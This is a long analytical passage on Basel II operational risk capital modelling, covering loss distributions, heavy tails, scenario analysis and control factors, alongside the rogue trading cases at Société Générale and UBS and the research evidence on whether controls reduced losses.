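There is little published evidence on how often managers hid losses. The most direct comes from *Internal loss data collection implementation*, for which Bryce, Webb and Adams interviewed five operational risk specialists at one large British financial institution. One recalled that the marketing department would previously have absorbed a loss in its budget, where nobody would have recognised it as one. The specialists believed that staff had become more open after being assured that they would not be blamed. That may be true, but the specialists ran the data collection themselves, and the researchers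 did not interview the marketing department. The specialists still saw a risk that employees would keep quiet if they were at fault or if their unit's capital charge would go up.

The 2008 exercise offers a rough check on under-reporting. Banks that used or planned to use the AMA had usually had their data inspected more closely. Relative to gross income, the typical AMA bank recorded almost three times as many losses of €1 million or more as the typical bank using a simpler approach. The Committee suggested that better record-keeping might explain part of the difference. But for all losses of €20,000 or more, the two groups' rates were close, at about 27 and 24 a year per €1 billion of income. Poor record-keeping should miss small losses more often than large ones, so the gap in large losses probably comes more from the AMA banks' bigger and more complex businesses.

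Both groups may have hidden losses to a similar extent, which this comparison would not detect. A department can hide a €50,000 loss in a marketing budget but not a €50 million one, so deliberate concealment by managers probably distorts the number of recorded losses more than their total value. Managers can more easily misrepresent a large loss by admitting the amount and blaming bad luck in the market.

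## Modelling a once-in-a-thousand-years loss, 2001 to 2014

A bank that chose the Advanced Measurement Approach had to use its loss records to estimate the total operational loss that it had only a one in a thousand chance of exceeding in the coming year. Basel II let the bank start with three years of records. For the rarer losses, it relied on other banks' experience, its managers' opinions and a mathematical curve that extended beyond any loss the bank had seen.

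### The rules

The rules now set out in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let a bank build any model that allowed for rare, severe losses and met the 99.9 per cent standard over one year, but the bank had to use four kinds of information.

| Input | What the bank had to use | What it might contain about rogue trading |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data | Five years of its own losses, or three when it first adopted the AMA | Usually nothing, or a few small cases |
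| External data | Relevant losses at other banks, with their size and causes | Daiwa's loss of $1.1 billion |
| Scenario analysis | Estimates of severe but plausible losses by managers and risk specialists | How often a trader might lose €100 million |
| Business environment and internal control factors | Indicators such as staff turnover, growth and audit results | An audit finding that a trader also settles trades |

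The bank decided how much weight to give each input and had to justify its choice to its supervisor. It needed capital for both expected and unexpected losses, unless it could show that it already allowed for the expected ones in its ordinary business. If it calculated different kinds of loss separately, it had to hold at least the sum of the results, unless the supervisor accepted its evidence that the worst losses were unlikely to happen at the same time.

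Insurance could reduce the charge by at most 20 per cent, so a bank with a charge of €3 billion could lower it by up to €600 million. The insurer needed a credit rating of at least A and had to be independent of the bank. The policy had to remain valid if the bank failed, and the bank had to allow for the possibility that the insurer would not pay.

Banks had a financial reason to do this work. According to *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013), the AMA charge would normally be lower than the Standardised Approach charge, though some regulators limited the saving, for example to 25 per cent. With that limit, the large bank in the earlier example, which had a standardised charge of €3.12 billion, would face a charge of at least €2.34 billion.

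### A random number of random amounts

*Functional Correlation Approach to Operational Risk in Banking Organizations*, by Kühn and Neu, describes three versions of the AMA that banks and supervisors initially discussed. The internal measurement approach multiplied the expected loss in each cell of the Committee's grid by a fixed factor, much like the method of January 2001. The scorecard approach let experts adjust the estimates. The loss distribution approach, which Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001) set out at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, applied the methods that insurers use to estimate a year's claims. Major banks in most parts of the world later adopted the loss distribution approach.

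The approach treats a year's loss as a random number of random amounts. If N is the number of losses and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, then:

annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The bank estimates the number of losses and their sizes separately. Most banks assume that the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If a bank has recorded an average of 25 losses a year above €1 million, about 95 per cent of years would have between 16 and 35 such losses. To estimate the sizes, the bank fits a curve to its loss data. The curve gives the probability that a loss will exceed any given amount.

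A computer then randomly picks how many losses occur in an imaginary year, say 22, draws that many amounts from the curve and adds them up. It repeats this for perhaps a million years, ranks the totals and reads off the 99.9 per cent quantile.

### The largest of 25,000 losses

For heavy-tailed losses, where a few enormous cases dominate, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. The worst years are usually bad because of one huge loss, not many moderate ones. The chance of a year's losses exceeding some very large amount is therefore roughly the average number of losses multiplied by the chance that a single loss exceeds it. For the 99.9 per cent quantile:

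25 × chance that one loss exceeds the quantile = 1/1,000

Each loss must therefore have a one in 25,000 chance of exceeding the quantile. In the general form that Shevchenko and Peters give, the annual quantile at level q is close to the single-loss quantile at level

p = 1 − (1 − q) / E[N]

where E[N] is the average number of losses a year. At 25 losses a year, the bank would have 25,000 losses in a thousand years, and it is trying to guess roughly the size of the largest. After five years it has seen 125.

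To make that guess, it needs a formula for the sizes. A common choice for large losses is the Pareto distribution:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (x / €1 million)^(−1/ξ)

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is, or how slowly losses become rarer as they get larger. At ξ = 1, losses above €10 million are ten times rarer than losses above €1 million, and losses above €100 million are ten times rarer again. At lower values of ξ, large losses are rarer still. Setting the chance to one in 25,000 gives:

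99.9 per cent annual loss ≈ €1 million × 25,000^ξ

The table shows the result for three values of ξ, along with what the bank could expect to see in five years of records.

| ξ | Average size of a loss | Losses above €10 million in five years | Losses above €100 million in five years | 99.9 per cent annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | €5 million | 7.0 | 0.4 | €3.3 billion |
| 0.9 | €10 million | 9.7 | 0.7 | €9.1 billion |
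| 1.0 | Infinite | 12.5 | 1.3 | €25 billion |

At ξ = 0.8, the result is close to the €3.0 billion that the large bank would need under the Basic Indicator Approach. At ξ = 1.0, it is more than the bank's annual gross income. Yet a bank that has had ten losses above €10 million, including one above €100 million, could easily have any of the three values of ξ.

If the best estimate from the 125 losses is 0.9, the 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 0.74 to 1.06. The corresponding annual loss ranges from €1.8 billion to €45 billion. To narrow the margin to about 10 per cent of the annual loss, the bank would need some 35,000 losses, which would take 1,400 years to collect. Even this assumes that the Pareto formula is exactly right and that the bank's business and controls stay the same.

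### Infinite averages

Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, used the 2001 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee to estimate how heavy the tail was. The paper applied extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. This method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible version of the curve above, only to losses over a high threshold. Moscadelli found that the distribution described the large losses well.

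*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), which defends such models, reports Moscadelli's results for the eight business lines as the inverse of ξ. Converted to ξ, they range from about 0.8 to 1.4. The estimate of ξ was above 1 in six business lines, and statistically significantly so in two of them.

When ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. For example, if 1 is divided by a random number between 0 and 1, half the results are below 2, but one in a thousand is above 1,000 and one in a million is above a million. These rare results are so large that the average never converges, however many numbers are drawn. A bank with losses like this cannot learn its expected loss by keeping records for longer, since one new loss may be larger than all the previous ones together.

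No bank can lose an infinite amount, so nobody should take the infinite average literally. The curve is a problem in practice because it assigns noticeable probabilities to absurdly large losses. The example bank's 99.9 per cent annual loss would be €4.6 billion with the lowest of Moscadelli's estimates and €1.9 trillion, nearly a hundred times its gross income, with the highest.

Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to another problem, which concerns diversification. A bank normally expects two independent businesses to need less capital together than separately, because they rarely have their worst years at the same time. Under the shortcut, two businesses like the one in the example need 13 per cent less capital together at ξ = 0.8, the same amount at ξ = 1, and 15 per cent more at ξ = 1.2. When ξ is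 above 1, adding up the separate results, which the Basel rules treated as the cautious default, therefore gives too little capital.

### How much data would be enough

A bank could try to avoid choosing a formula by ranking its actual losses and reading off the quantile. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many losses this would take if they followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. To estimate the 99.9 per cent quantile of a single loss to within 10 per cent, a bank would need 140,986 losses. With only 1,000, the margin of error would be larger than the estimate.

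The Basel standard was harder to meet because it applied to the whole year's losses. A bank with ten losses a year would need records of about a million losses, which would take 100,000 years to collect. Shevchenko and Peters wrote in 2013 that even the largest external databases fell short of this. The ORX pool has since passed a million losses, but they come from 79 banks with different businesses and controls, so they cannot replace a million losses from one bank.

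In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues had already examined whether banks could meet the 99.9 per cent standard with the data available. In a Toronto lecture, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, Mignola (2010) called many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules. The Committee eventually withdrew the AMA, but in 2010 banks were still seeking approval for their models.

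### Choosing a curve

The data could not show which curve was right, so much depended on the statistician's choice. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that used the AMA or were preparing to. Of these, 39 used the Poisson distribution for the number of losses, but they varied more in how they modelled the size of losses. Fourteen fitted a lognormal distribution to the whole range of losses, and seven fitted a Weibull. Thirteen used the generalised Pareto distribution for the tail.

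Suppose the bank in the example models the amount by which each loss exceeds €1 million with a lognormal curve instead of its Pareto curve (ξ = 0.9), keeping the same median loss and the same share of losses above €10 million. The shortcut then gives a 99.9 per cent annual loss of about €0.6 billion instead of €9.1 billion. The lognormal curve implies one loss above €100 million every 20 years and the Pareto curve one every seven, so the bank could not tell from five years without such a loss which curve was right.

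Some banks also capped the size of losses in their models. At ξ = 1, a cap of €5 billion on any single loss would reduce the example's result from €25 billion to little more than €5 billion. The bank's choice of cap would then affect the result more than its data would. The Committee told banks to document why such caps were acceptable.

To help banks choose, the Committee recommended criteria from a paper by the economists Kabir Dutta and Jason Perry. One was whether the model produced a "realistic" estimate of capital. This is a sensible reason to reject an estimate of €1.9 trillion, but a bank and its supervisor can apply the criterion only if they know roughly what the answer should be before they run the model.

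The capital figures that banks actually used were fairly ordinary. Shevchenko and Peters put the operational risk capital of major Australian banks in 2012 at A$1.8 billion to A$2.5 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of their total capital. In 2001, with hardly any data, the Committee had aimed for 12 per cent of minimum capital. The models were uncertain enough that banks could have worked backwards from an acceptable figure, though the similarity does not prove that they did.

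### Rogue trading as a scenario

A bank's records usually contained too little rogue trading to model. Internal fraud in trading and sales made up 0.02 per cent of the losses of $10,000 or more that 23 American banks reported to regulators in 2004, and 0.10 per cent of their cost, according to figures that Shevchenko and Peters reproduce. This amounts to about four cases a year, which together cost less than $10 million. External data also had a gap, because companies that collapse generally do not contribute their losses. Barings, which collapsed after its rogue trading loss, would have been missing from a pool of such data.

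*Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Model for Operational Risk* (2011) uses the €4.9 billion that the French bank Société Générale lost in 2008 to justify models that allow infinite means. The argument requires only that such a loss be possible, not that it be typical. In the worked example, a loss of this size would occur about once in 1,600 years at ξ = 0.8 and once in 200 years at ξ = 1.

Banks therefore relied on scenario analysis to include rogue trading in their models. In the Basel Committee's survey, 38 of the 42 banks held scenario workshops. Managers from trading, settlement and risk control might discuss a case such as Barings and estimate how often something similar could happen at their own bank. Many managers know little about probability, so the wording of the question matters. Shevchenko and Peters report that experts find it easiest to say how often they expect a loss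 above a given amount.

Suppose managers at a workshop expect a rogue trading loss of at least €10 million once every five years, and one of at least €100 million once every 50 years. These answers imply that ξ = 1 and that the once-in-a-thousand-years loss is €2.0 billion. If the managers say 40 years instead of 50, the estimate rises to €3.5 billion. If they say 60, it falls to €1.4 billion. No manager has enough experience of rogue traders to tell a 40-year event from a 60-year one.

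The Committee also asked the banks whether they took explicit steps against five well-known biases in such estimates.

| Bias | How it might distort an estimate of rogue trading | Banks taking steps against it, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The bank has never caught a rogue trader, so staff conclude that the risk is small | 17 |
| Motivational bias | The head of trading gives a low estimate to reduce the desk's capital charge | 14 |
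| Availability | Estimates rise after a scandal in the news | 13 |
| Anchoring | The briefing paper mentions a loss of €50 million, and the estimates stay close to it | 11 |
| Partition dependence | Staff spread their answers across the ranges on a form, so different ranges give different estimates | 11 |

Motivational bias is the most worrying of these biases for rogue trading, because the people who know a trading desk best have the same reason to play down its risks as to hide its losses. Leeson's superiors would have been among the obvious experts to consult on Barings' futures business.

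Despite these weaknesses, scenarios often had more influence on capital than recorded losses. At banks that used scenarios directly in the calculation, they accounted for a median of 55 per cent of the charge. The equivalent medians were 37 per cent for external data and 31 per cent for internal data. Among banks that used scenarios directly, they contributed 84 per cent at the typical Japanese bank but only 33 per cent at the typical North American one. Four banks based their models on scenarios alone. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes scenario analysis as "very subjective" and recommends combining it with actual losses, but most banks had hardly any rogue trading losses to use.

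### The small weight of controls

Control factors were the input most relevant to preventing another collapse like Barings. The rules required a bank to quantify each factor where possible and to check the results against its losses over time.

All 42 banks used such factors in managing their risks, but only ten reported that the factors contributed directly to capital. At those ten, the median contribution was 11 per cent, which is €330 million for a bank with a charge of €3 billion. That sum covers all the controls in all the bank's businesses, so the bank could hope to save only a small part of it by separating trading from settlement in one office. Changing the curve in the example cut the estimate by €8.5 billion, so a bank that wanted a lower charge had more to gain from changing its statistical model than from improving its settlement controls.

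Controls also had some influence through other inputs. The survey found that 29 banks used the factors indirectly, for instance by discussing them in scenario workshops, where participants who knew of a weak control could raise their estimate of losses. But only 18 of the 42 banks used audit results in the calculation, even indirectly. At the others, a warning like the one from Barings' auditors in August 1994 would have affected the charge only if somebody mentioned it in a workshop.

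The Basel Committee called the problem of reliably linking these indicators to a bank's true risk "yet unsolved". Banks had described much the same difficulty in 1998. Comparing the indicators with losses was of limited help, because a good control prevents the losses that would show its value. The comparison could also mislead while a fraud was still hidden. At Daiwa, for example, the clean record would have seemed to confirm a good score.

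### What banks learned from building the models

Defenders of the AMA could accept much of this criticism and still argue that building the models taught banks about their weaknesses. Guidance from the OCC (2003) described the AMA standards as a foundation for managing operational risk throughout a bank. Shevchenko and Peters saw the approach as an incentive to invest in better risk management, and thought regulatory approval would show the market that a bank had done so.

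Some evidence supports this view. The Basel Committee's supervisors found well-run workshops effective in getting managers to identify the main operational risks in their businesses. *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk*, a case study of one large financial institution, modelled two types of loss in two business lines and estimated how better management would affect profits after allowing for the cost of capital. The study concludes that active management could bring substantial savings. But these savings were estimates, and neither the study nor the supervisors measured whether banks that built such models later had less fraud.

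A workshop might have helped at Barings, where the treasurer, the settlement staff and the auditors had each noticed part of the problem. If somebody had asked them together how a trader could lose £100 million, they might have worked out the answer, though managers would still have had to act on it.

A bank could hold such a workshop without calculating a 99.9 per cent quantile, which would avoid giving the head of trading a reason to lower the estimate. The defenders' best reply is that senior managers might never have paid for the workshops or attended them without the prospect of a lower capital charge.

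## Rogue trading after Basel II and the evidence on control, 2002 to 2022

Basel II did not end rogue trading. Two large cases came to light while the Basel Committee was still writing the rules, and two more after banks began applying them.

| Bank | Discovered | Loss | Stage of Basel II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | February 2002 | About $700 million | Committee still consulting |
| National Australia Bank | January 2004 | A$360 million | Final text five months away |
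| Société Générale | January 2008 | €4.9 billion | Banks' own models newly permitted |
| UBS | September 2011 | $2.3 billion | Bank already using its own model |

The loss at Allied Irish Banks happened at its American subsidiary, Allfirst. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, cite it and the loss at Daiwa as examples of how large operational losses can be. The Australian regulator told National Australia Bank to raise its target capital ratio to 10 per cent only after the bank had suffered its loss.

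Société Générale discovered the losses of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, within weeks of the date when banks could start using the AMA. The new charge had hardly had time to change anything, although banks had known the final text since 2004. The case is more useful for showing how large a rogue trading loss could be relative to a bank's operational risk capital. In 2006 Deutsche Bank put its operational risk capital at €3.3 billion and JPMorgan Chase put its own at $5.7 billion, according to Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2009), in *The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions*. Kerviel's €4.9 billion loss was about one and a half times Deutsche Bank's figure, which covered operational losses of every kind.

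UBS is a better test. Its internal model met the AMA standard, according to a footnote in the European Central Bank's *A reflection on recent developments in the operational risk management frameworks* (2011). The bank could also absorb the loss. According to UBS (2011), its shareholders' equity was CHF 47.3 billion at the end of June 2011. The loss was roughly 4 per cent of that, whereas Leeson lost 2.6 times Barings' recorded capital. UBS still made a profit of about CHF 1.0 billion in the quarter in which it took the loss, so this failure of control never endangered its creditors.

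### The alerts at UBS

Kweku Adoboli worked in London on a desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investment funds whose shares trade like those of a company. He bet on share-index futures and hid the risk behind fictitious trades that seemed to offset it. The bank's system let him enter a futures trade with a counterparty called "internal" without naming another desk or creating a matching entry in its books, and no outsider had to confirm such a trade.

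Unlike Leeson, Adoboli did not run the back office. Three separate departments checked his desk: operations, which processed its trades; product control, which verified its profits; and risk control. Between them, these departments and his managers received many warnings. The table draws on the *Final Notice* (2012) from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA).

| Date in 2011 | Alert | Response |
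|---|---|---|
| January to June | The desk's revenue reaches $21 million in the first quarter and $52 million in the second, after $9 million in the whole of 2010 | Neither managers nor product control ask how |
| 23 June to 15 July | The desk exceeds its risk limits four times | On two occasions nobody takes any specific action |
| 8 August | Operations finds futures trades that the desk booked late | The supervisor accepts Adoboli's word that he will correct them |
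| August | Adoboli asks product control to leave $1.6 billion of supposed booking errors out of the profit figures | A junior controller agrees without an adequate challenge |
| 19 August | Operations reports internal futures trades with nobody on the other side | The supervisor calls the practice unacceptable but does not properly investigate |
| 24 August | A discrepancy of CHF 209 million from the July accounts is still unexplained | A committee concludes that no money is at risk |

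On one of the four occasions in June and July, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. The desk's limit was $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission, according to the Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012).

UBS had also built a computer system to help supervisors spot suspicious trading. Its report on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades went to Adoboli's former supervisor in London, although a manager in New York had taken over in April. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and from then on it went only to the traders on the desk.

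UBS had segregation of duties, but its control staff did not use their independence. Operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear up discrepancies. The FSA thought that some may have sided with traders because they hoped to become traders themselves. Adoboli's desk produced so many errors that junior staff had come to expect them. UBS fits well with the account of control failures in *Operational Losses*, a master's thesis on seven trading disasters. Morat (2017) argues there that banks often pile up overlapping controls, which leave responsibilities unclear and create a false sense of protection.

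The bank's measurement of operational risk also failed to detect the danger. According to FINMA, it relied largely on a self-assessment that traders and internal controllers carried out once a year. This was too infrequent to catch the fraud, since Adoboli's largest losses built up within a few months. Neither regulator reports that the ignored alerts raised the bank's capital charge before the fraud came out.

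### A review of the right risk

Prompted by Kerviel's losses, UBS's operational risk department completed a "Rogue Trader Review" in July 2008. The department found no weakness that a trader could systematically exploit for long. But it found that supervisors lacked useful information, that control staff were too reluctant to challenge traders, and that reports on cancelled and amended trades were not revealing unusual patterns. It also suggested a separate review of controls over the ETF business, because that business was more complex than others.

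The bank sent these findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with its plans. Adoboli began concealing trades in December 2008, five months after the review. Two years later the department checked on progress and concluded that the new computer system and some staff training had dealt with the weaknesses, and that the ETF business needed no separate review because internal auditors had recently covered it.

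Those auditors had reported in June 2010 that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed and that nobody monitored how they used the alerts. The auditors graded these problems as medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear of them, and the auditors could close them by looking at evidence of a remedy without testing whether it worked. In July 2011 the auditors found a more serious problem with the data behind the alerts and gave managers until 31 December to fix it, but Adoboli's losses came out on 14 September.

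Barings' auditors found the crucial weakness, but its managers ignored them. At UBS, the specialists found several of the crucial weaknesses but accepted too easily that the bank had fixed them. The regulator made the same mistake in 2008.

### What supervisors asked for, 2008 to 2012

Supervisors responded to these losses mostly by focusing on control. In March 2008 the British regulator issued guidance on front-office culture, limits on traders, and whether control staff were willing to question traders. UBS took this guidance into account in its review.

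The Committee of European Banking Supervisors followed in October 2010 with its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*, which contains five principles on governance, ten on internal controls and two on internal reporting. Banks had to limit how much each trader could buy and sell, record traders' calls, and build in warnings for breaches of policy, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010). The committee dropped a demand for "push-button" audits after banks responded to its consultation.

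*Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*, a trade press report, gives the end of June 2011 as the deadline for implementing the guidelines across Europe. It quotes Sam Lee, an operational risk manager at Royal Bank of Canada, who called them a "starting point" that left national regulators room to go further. Adoboli's desk first broke its limits on 23 June, a week before the deadline. UBS already had limits and automatic warnings, so requiring them would not have helped unless somebody also made the bank's managers act on them.

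In June 2011 the Basel Committee revised its principles for managing operational risk. The eleven principles listed by the ECB mostly concern directors and senior managers, who should set a strong risk culture, approve the bank's appetite for risk, and assess the risks of new products. Capital and segregation of duties do not appear in any of the headings.

The ECB doubted that the Standardised Approach, which set capital as a percentage of income, gave enough protection against losses as large as the recent ones. Regulators were considering higher percentages and new incentives for banks to adopt the AMA. UBS was an awkward example to use in support of those incentives, since it had already adopted an advanced model. The ECB also pointed out that rogue trading combines operational and market risk, which the rules measured separately. The trader conceals the position through fraud, and market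 movements then determine the size of the loss.

FINMA used stronger measures against UBS itself. It capped the risk-weighted assets of the investment bank and of the London branch, and lowered the caps over time. It banned the investment bank from making acquisitions and required FINMA approval for any new business likely to make operations more complex. A bank can meet a higher capital charge by issuing shares and then keep growing, but issuing shares does not raise a cap. In November 2012, fourteen months after the loss, FINMA was still examining whether UBS needed more capital for operational risk.

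Britain's FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, about 2 per cent of what Adoboli had lost. It based the fine on 15 per cent of a year's revenue at the trading division, took off 30 per cent for early settlement, and saw no need to add anything for deterrence. UBS took back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from employees involved, which was more than the fine. Goodhart had argued in 2001 that regulators should use pay rather than capital to control operational risk.

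### Profits that a bank may later disown

The manager who congratulated Adoboli behaved much as *The Return of the Rogue* (Krawiec, 2009) would have predicted. Krawiec, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, argued that the banks most exposed to rogue trading are the least likely to estimate the risk honestly. Often the people who should assess the risk have decided to overlook the signs because the trading is profitable, and the bank can blame a rogue trader when the profits stop.

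The usual objection to regulating operational risk is that it is unnecessary, because no bank wants to be defrauded. Krawiec accepted this for small, frequent losses such as clerical errors, which a bank has every reason to reduce as long as the savings exceed the cost. But a bank has less reason to stop a trader who breaks the rules, because that trader also brings in money in most years.

Suppose a bank with capital of €2 billion tolerates a trader who exceeds the limits. The trader has a 99 per cent chance of earning €30 million in a year and a 1 per cent chance of losing €5 billion. Counting everyone who might bear the loss, the expected result is negative:

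0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −€20.3 million

But shareholders can lose no more than the bank's capital, so for them the sum is:

0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 2,000 = +€9.7 million

The example also provides an argument for the capital charge that Krawiec's critique does not refute. If the bank had to hold €3 billion, the shareholders' expected gain would become a loss of €0.3 million, and they would have a reason to stop the trader. The charge has this effect only when the possible loss exceeds the bank's capital, as it did at Barings. At UBS, the shareholders already stood to bear the whole loss. The people who gained from ignoring rogue trading were managers and traders whose bonuses rose with profits, and extra capital does not change that incentive.

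Some evidence supports her view of the incentives. In their 2008 draft, Chernobai and colleagues found that internal fraud was more frequent at more profitable American financial firms, which they took as a sign that firms tolerated it. According to FINMA, UBS gave Adoboli pay rises, bonuses and a place on a management programme after he had clearly and repeatedly broken its rules. Yet the FSA identified no financial benefit that UBS derived directly from its failings. Carelessness by managers who liked the results explains this evidence at least as well as a deliberate policy of tolerating fraud.

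Krawiec wrote that letting banks measure operational risk themselves was arguably the worst option open to the Committee. She expected some banks to "manage the model" instead of the risk, and to concentrate on frequent small losses because these were easier to count. In her view, lawyers, accountants and consultants would gain by exaggerating how well they could control the problem. She cited a forecast that spending on operational risk management would grow from $992 million in 2006 to $1.16 billion in 2009.

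She proposed cheaper alternatives. One was to require bank employees to take two consecutive weeks of holiday, which American regulators only "strongly encouraged". A trader who must renew false entries every few days cannot easily do so while away, and a colleague who takes over the positions may notice the entries. She also wanted examiners to concentrate on fast-growing businesses, implausible profits, back-office problems and warnings that nobody had followed up. UBS's ETF desk showed all four signs by July 2011. These proposals also depend on diligent examiners, but they direct examiners to evidence that existed in every major case.

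### Losses over time

Scandals show how controls fail, but a bank that stops a fraud early rarely makes the news, so studies of many banks can help show how often controls work. Three questions need separate answers: whether losses fell after Basel II, whether better control lowers losses, and whether the capital charge led to better control.

The longest international record of total losses is the ORX data that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, which cover 2002 to 2017. They adjusted the losses for inflation and, because the number of participating banks grew, for those banks' income. Losses rose sharply after the financial crisis and fell strongly from 2015. Almost all of the rise and fall came from improper business practices, such as selling unsound mortgage securities, mainly at large banks. Many of these losses were legal settlements and fines for conduct before the crisis.

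The decline is therefore weak evidence about rogue trading. If losses were divided as in the Committee's 2008 exercise, a rise of about 6 per cent in losses from business practices would cancel out a halving of losses from internal fraud.

Operational losses also depend on the economy. *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment* (Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov, 2020) used supervisory data on large American banks and found that losses were larger in bad economic conditions, partly because extreme losses became more frequent and severe. Losses from dealings with clients and the design of products rose particularly strongly. Aldasoro and colleagues trace some of this to earlier booms. When credit had grown unusually fast relative to the economy (by one standard deviation), losses were 8 per cent higher a year later. Unusually low interest rates had a larger effect,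 of 16 per cent. Some of the fall in losses after 2015 may reflect the end of the crisis.

Counting only the largest rogue trading cases avoids these problems but leaves too few to draw firm conclusions. The table at the start of this section lists four in ten years. If the underlying rate stayed at four a decade, about one decade in four would still have two or fewer by chance, so a quiet decade after UBS could not prove that controls had improved.

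Even the number of rogue trading losses is uncertain, because sources classify losses differently. Krawiec lists seven other financial firms with recent rogue trading losses, from $18 million at Merrill Lynch to CHF 2.86 billion at Credit Suisse. But the 2008 draft by Chernobai and colleagues lists the Credit Suisse loss among multi-billion losses attributed to errors or weak controls in valuing mortgage securities. Morat includes the "London Whale" trades at JPMorgan Chase, although they followed a strategy that the traders' unit had adopted.

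Any count also misses frauds that are still hidden. In the ORX data, banks took an average of 299 days to discover an internal fraud, compared with 117 for an external one. Adoboli kept his fraud hidden for nearly three years.

### Weak control and large losses

The best-known study of what causes operational losses is *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011). It examined publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and found that most could be traced to a breakdown of internal control. Firms that suffered losses tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk, more takeover defences, and chief executives who had larger stock options and bonuses relative to salary.

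According to their 2009 conference slides, the economists compared 176 firms, which had 925 losses in total, with firms that had reported none. They counted each firm's losses in each month, which gave 195,888 observations, and tested which features of the firm and the economy predicted losses. The average firm had one publicly reported loss about every 18 years. Losses were more frequent at firms close to financial distress, perhaps because these firms spent less on control.

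Their test of governance was much smaller, with 23 firms with losses and 242 without. Firms with more auditors on the board had less fraud, but director independence made no significant difference. The test of pay used 533 yearly observations from firms with losses and 1,527 from firms without. Generous options and bonuses were associated with more losses, but long-term incentive plans had no significant effect.

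Once a trader has lost $2 billion, investigators will nearly always find a missed alert. Judging how dangerous missed alerts are would also require counting the banks that missed similar alerts and lost nothing, and a database of public losses does not include them. The comparisons of governance and pay are more convincing because they also cover firms without losses.

Another difficulty is that public records can miss some losses. A bank with ten losses a year, half of them made public, would look as risky as a bank with five that all became public. In their draft, Chernobai and colleagues found that regulators, courts and customers had revealed most of the losses, rather than the firms themselves. This makes it less likely that well-run firms just hid their losses better, though large firms may still attract more attention.

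Later researchers had access to the confidential loss records that large American banks submit to supervisors. In 2019, Abdymomunov and Mihov linked these losses to regulators' assessments of each bank's risk management. In *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk* (2023), Curti, Fauver and Mihov found that banks with socially responsible policies towards their employees had lower operational losses per dollar of assets, including fewer severe ones. Both results fit the idea that management affects losses. But a supervisor may rate a bank lower because it has just had a large loss, and a well-run bank may treat its staff better for the same reasons it avoids fraud.

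Firmer evidence comes from a change in the law between 1996 and 1999, when American regulators relaxed their limits on banks' other financial businesses. In *Business complexity and risk management*, Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang compared banks that these limits had held back with other banks and with financial firms that had never been subject to them. Operational risk rose at the banks that were newly free to expand, and the researchers attribute the rise to management failures as the businesses became more complex. The comparison groups went through the same economic conditions, so the economy is a less likely explanation.

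Supervision seems to matter as well. Aldasoro and colleagues scored the quality of bank regulation and supervision in each region from 0 to 1. Their estimate implies that a 0.1 increase in the score was associated with operational losses about 40 per cent lower, relative to income, a year later, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 64 per cent. The paper itself gives a decline of 67 per cent after one year and more than 200 per cent after two, which cannot be right because losses cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. In a separate test, the same increase made an undiscovered loss more than twice as likely to come to light at any given time.

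### The charge and better control

The effect of capital is hard to isolate with the supervision score because the score combines four questions: whether a country has adopted the latest Basel capital standard, whether its supervisor is independent, whether examinations are effective, and whether supervision covers every institution. A country that introduced the capital charge and hired better examiners in the same year would score higher on two of them. If losses then fell, researchers could not tell from the score which change was responsible.

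Ideally, researchers would compare banks that faced the charge with similar banks that did not, as Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang did for deregulation. But almost every large bank in Europe came under Basel II at about the same time. The United States did not begin to phase it in until January 2009, and this delay might have allowed a comparison if the financial crisis had not struck in between. Comparing banks on the AMA with those on simpler approaches does not solve the problem either, because the two groups already differed before the charge took effect.

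In the 2009 slides by Chernobai and colleagues, most types of loss were significantly less frequent in the period coded as Basel II. This is not direct evidence that the rules reduced losses, because the sample ends in 2005, more than three years before American banks had to begin applying them. At most, banks were preparing for the rules. The lower frequency could also be due to American accounting law, which became stricter in 2002, or to the fact that many losses from the last years of the sample had probably not yet come to light.

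Shareholders may have given banks a reason to prevent fraud apart from the capital charge. A 2005 study by Perry and de Fontnouvelle, summarised in the same slides, examined how share prices reacted to announcements of operational losses. A bank's market value fell by about the amount of the loss when the cause was external, but by more when the cause was internal fraud, presumably because investors took the fraud as a sign of other weaknesses. Banks that improved their controls after Basel II might have been trying to avoid this larger fall in value.

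The best argument that the charge did some good is that it raised the status of operational risk staff, which Power had described as low. A manager whose work affects billions in required capital can more easily get a budget, a meeting with directors and an answer from the head of trading. This benefit does not depend on the accuracy of the bank's model.

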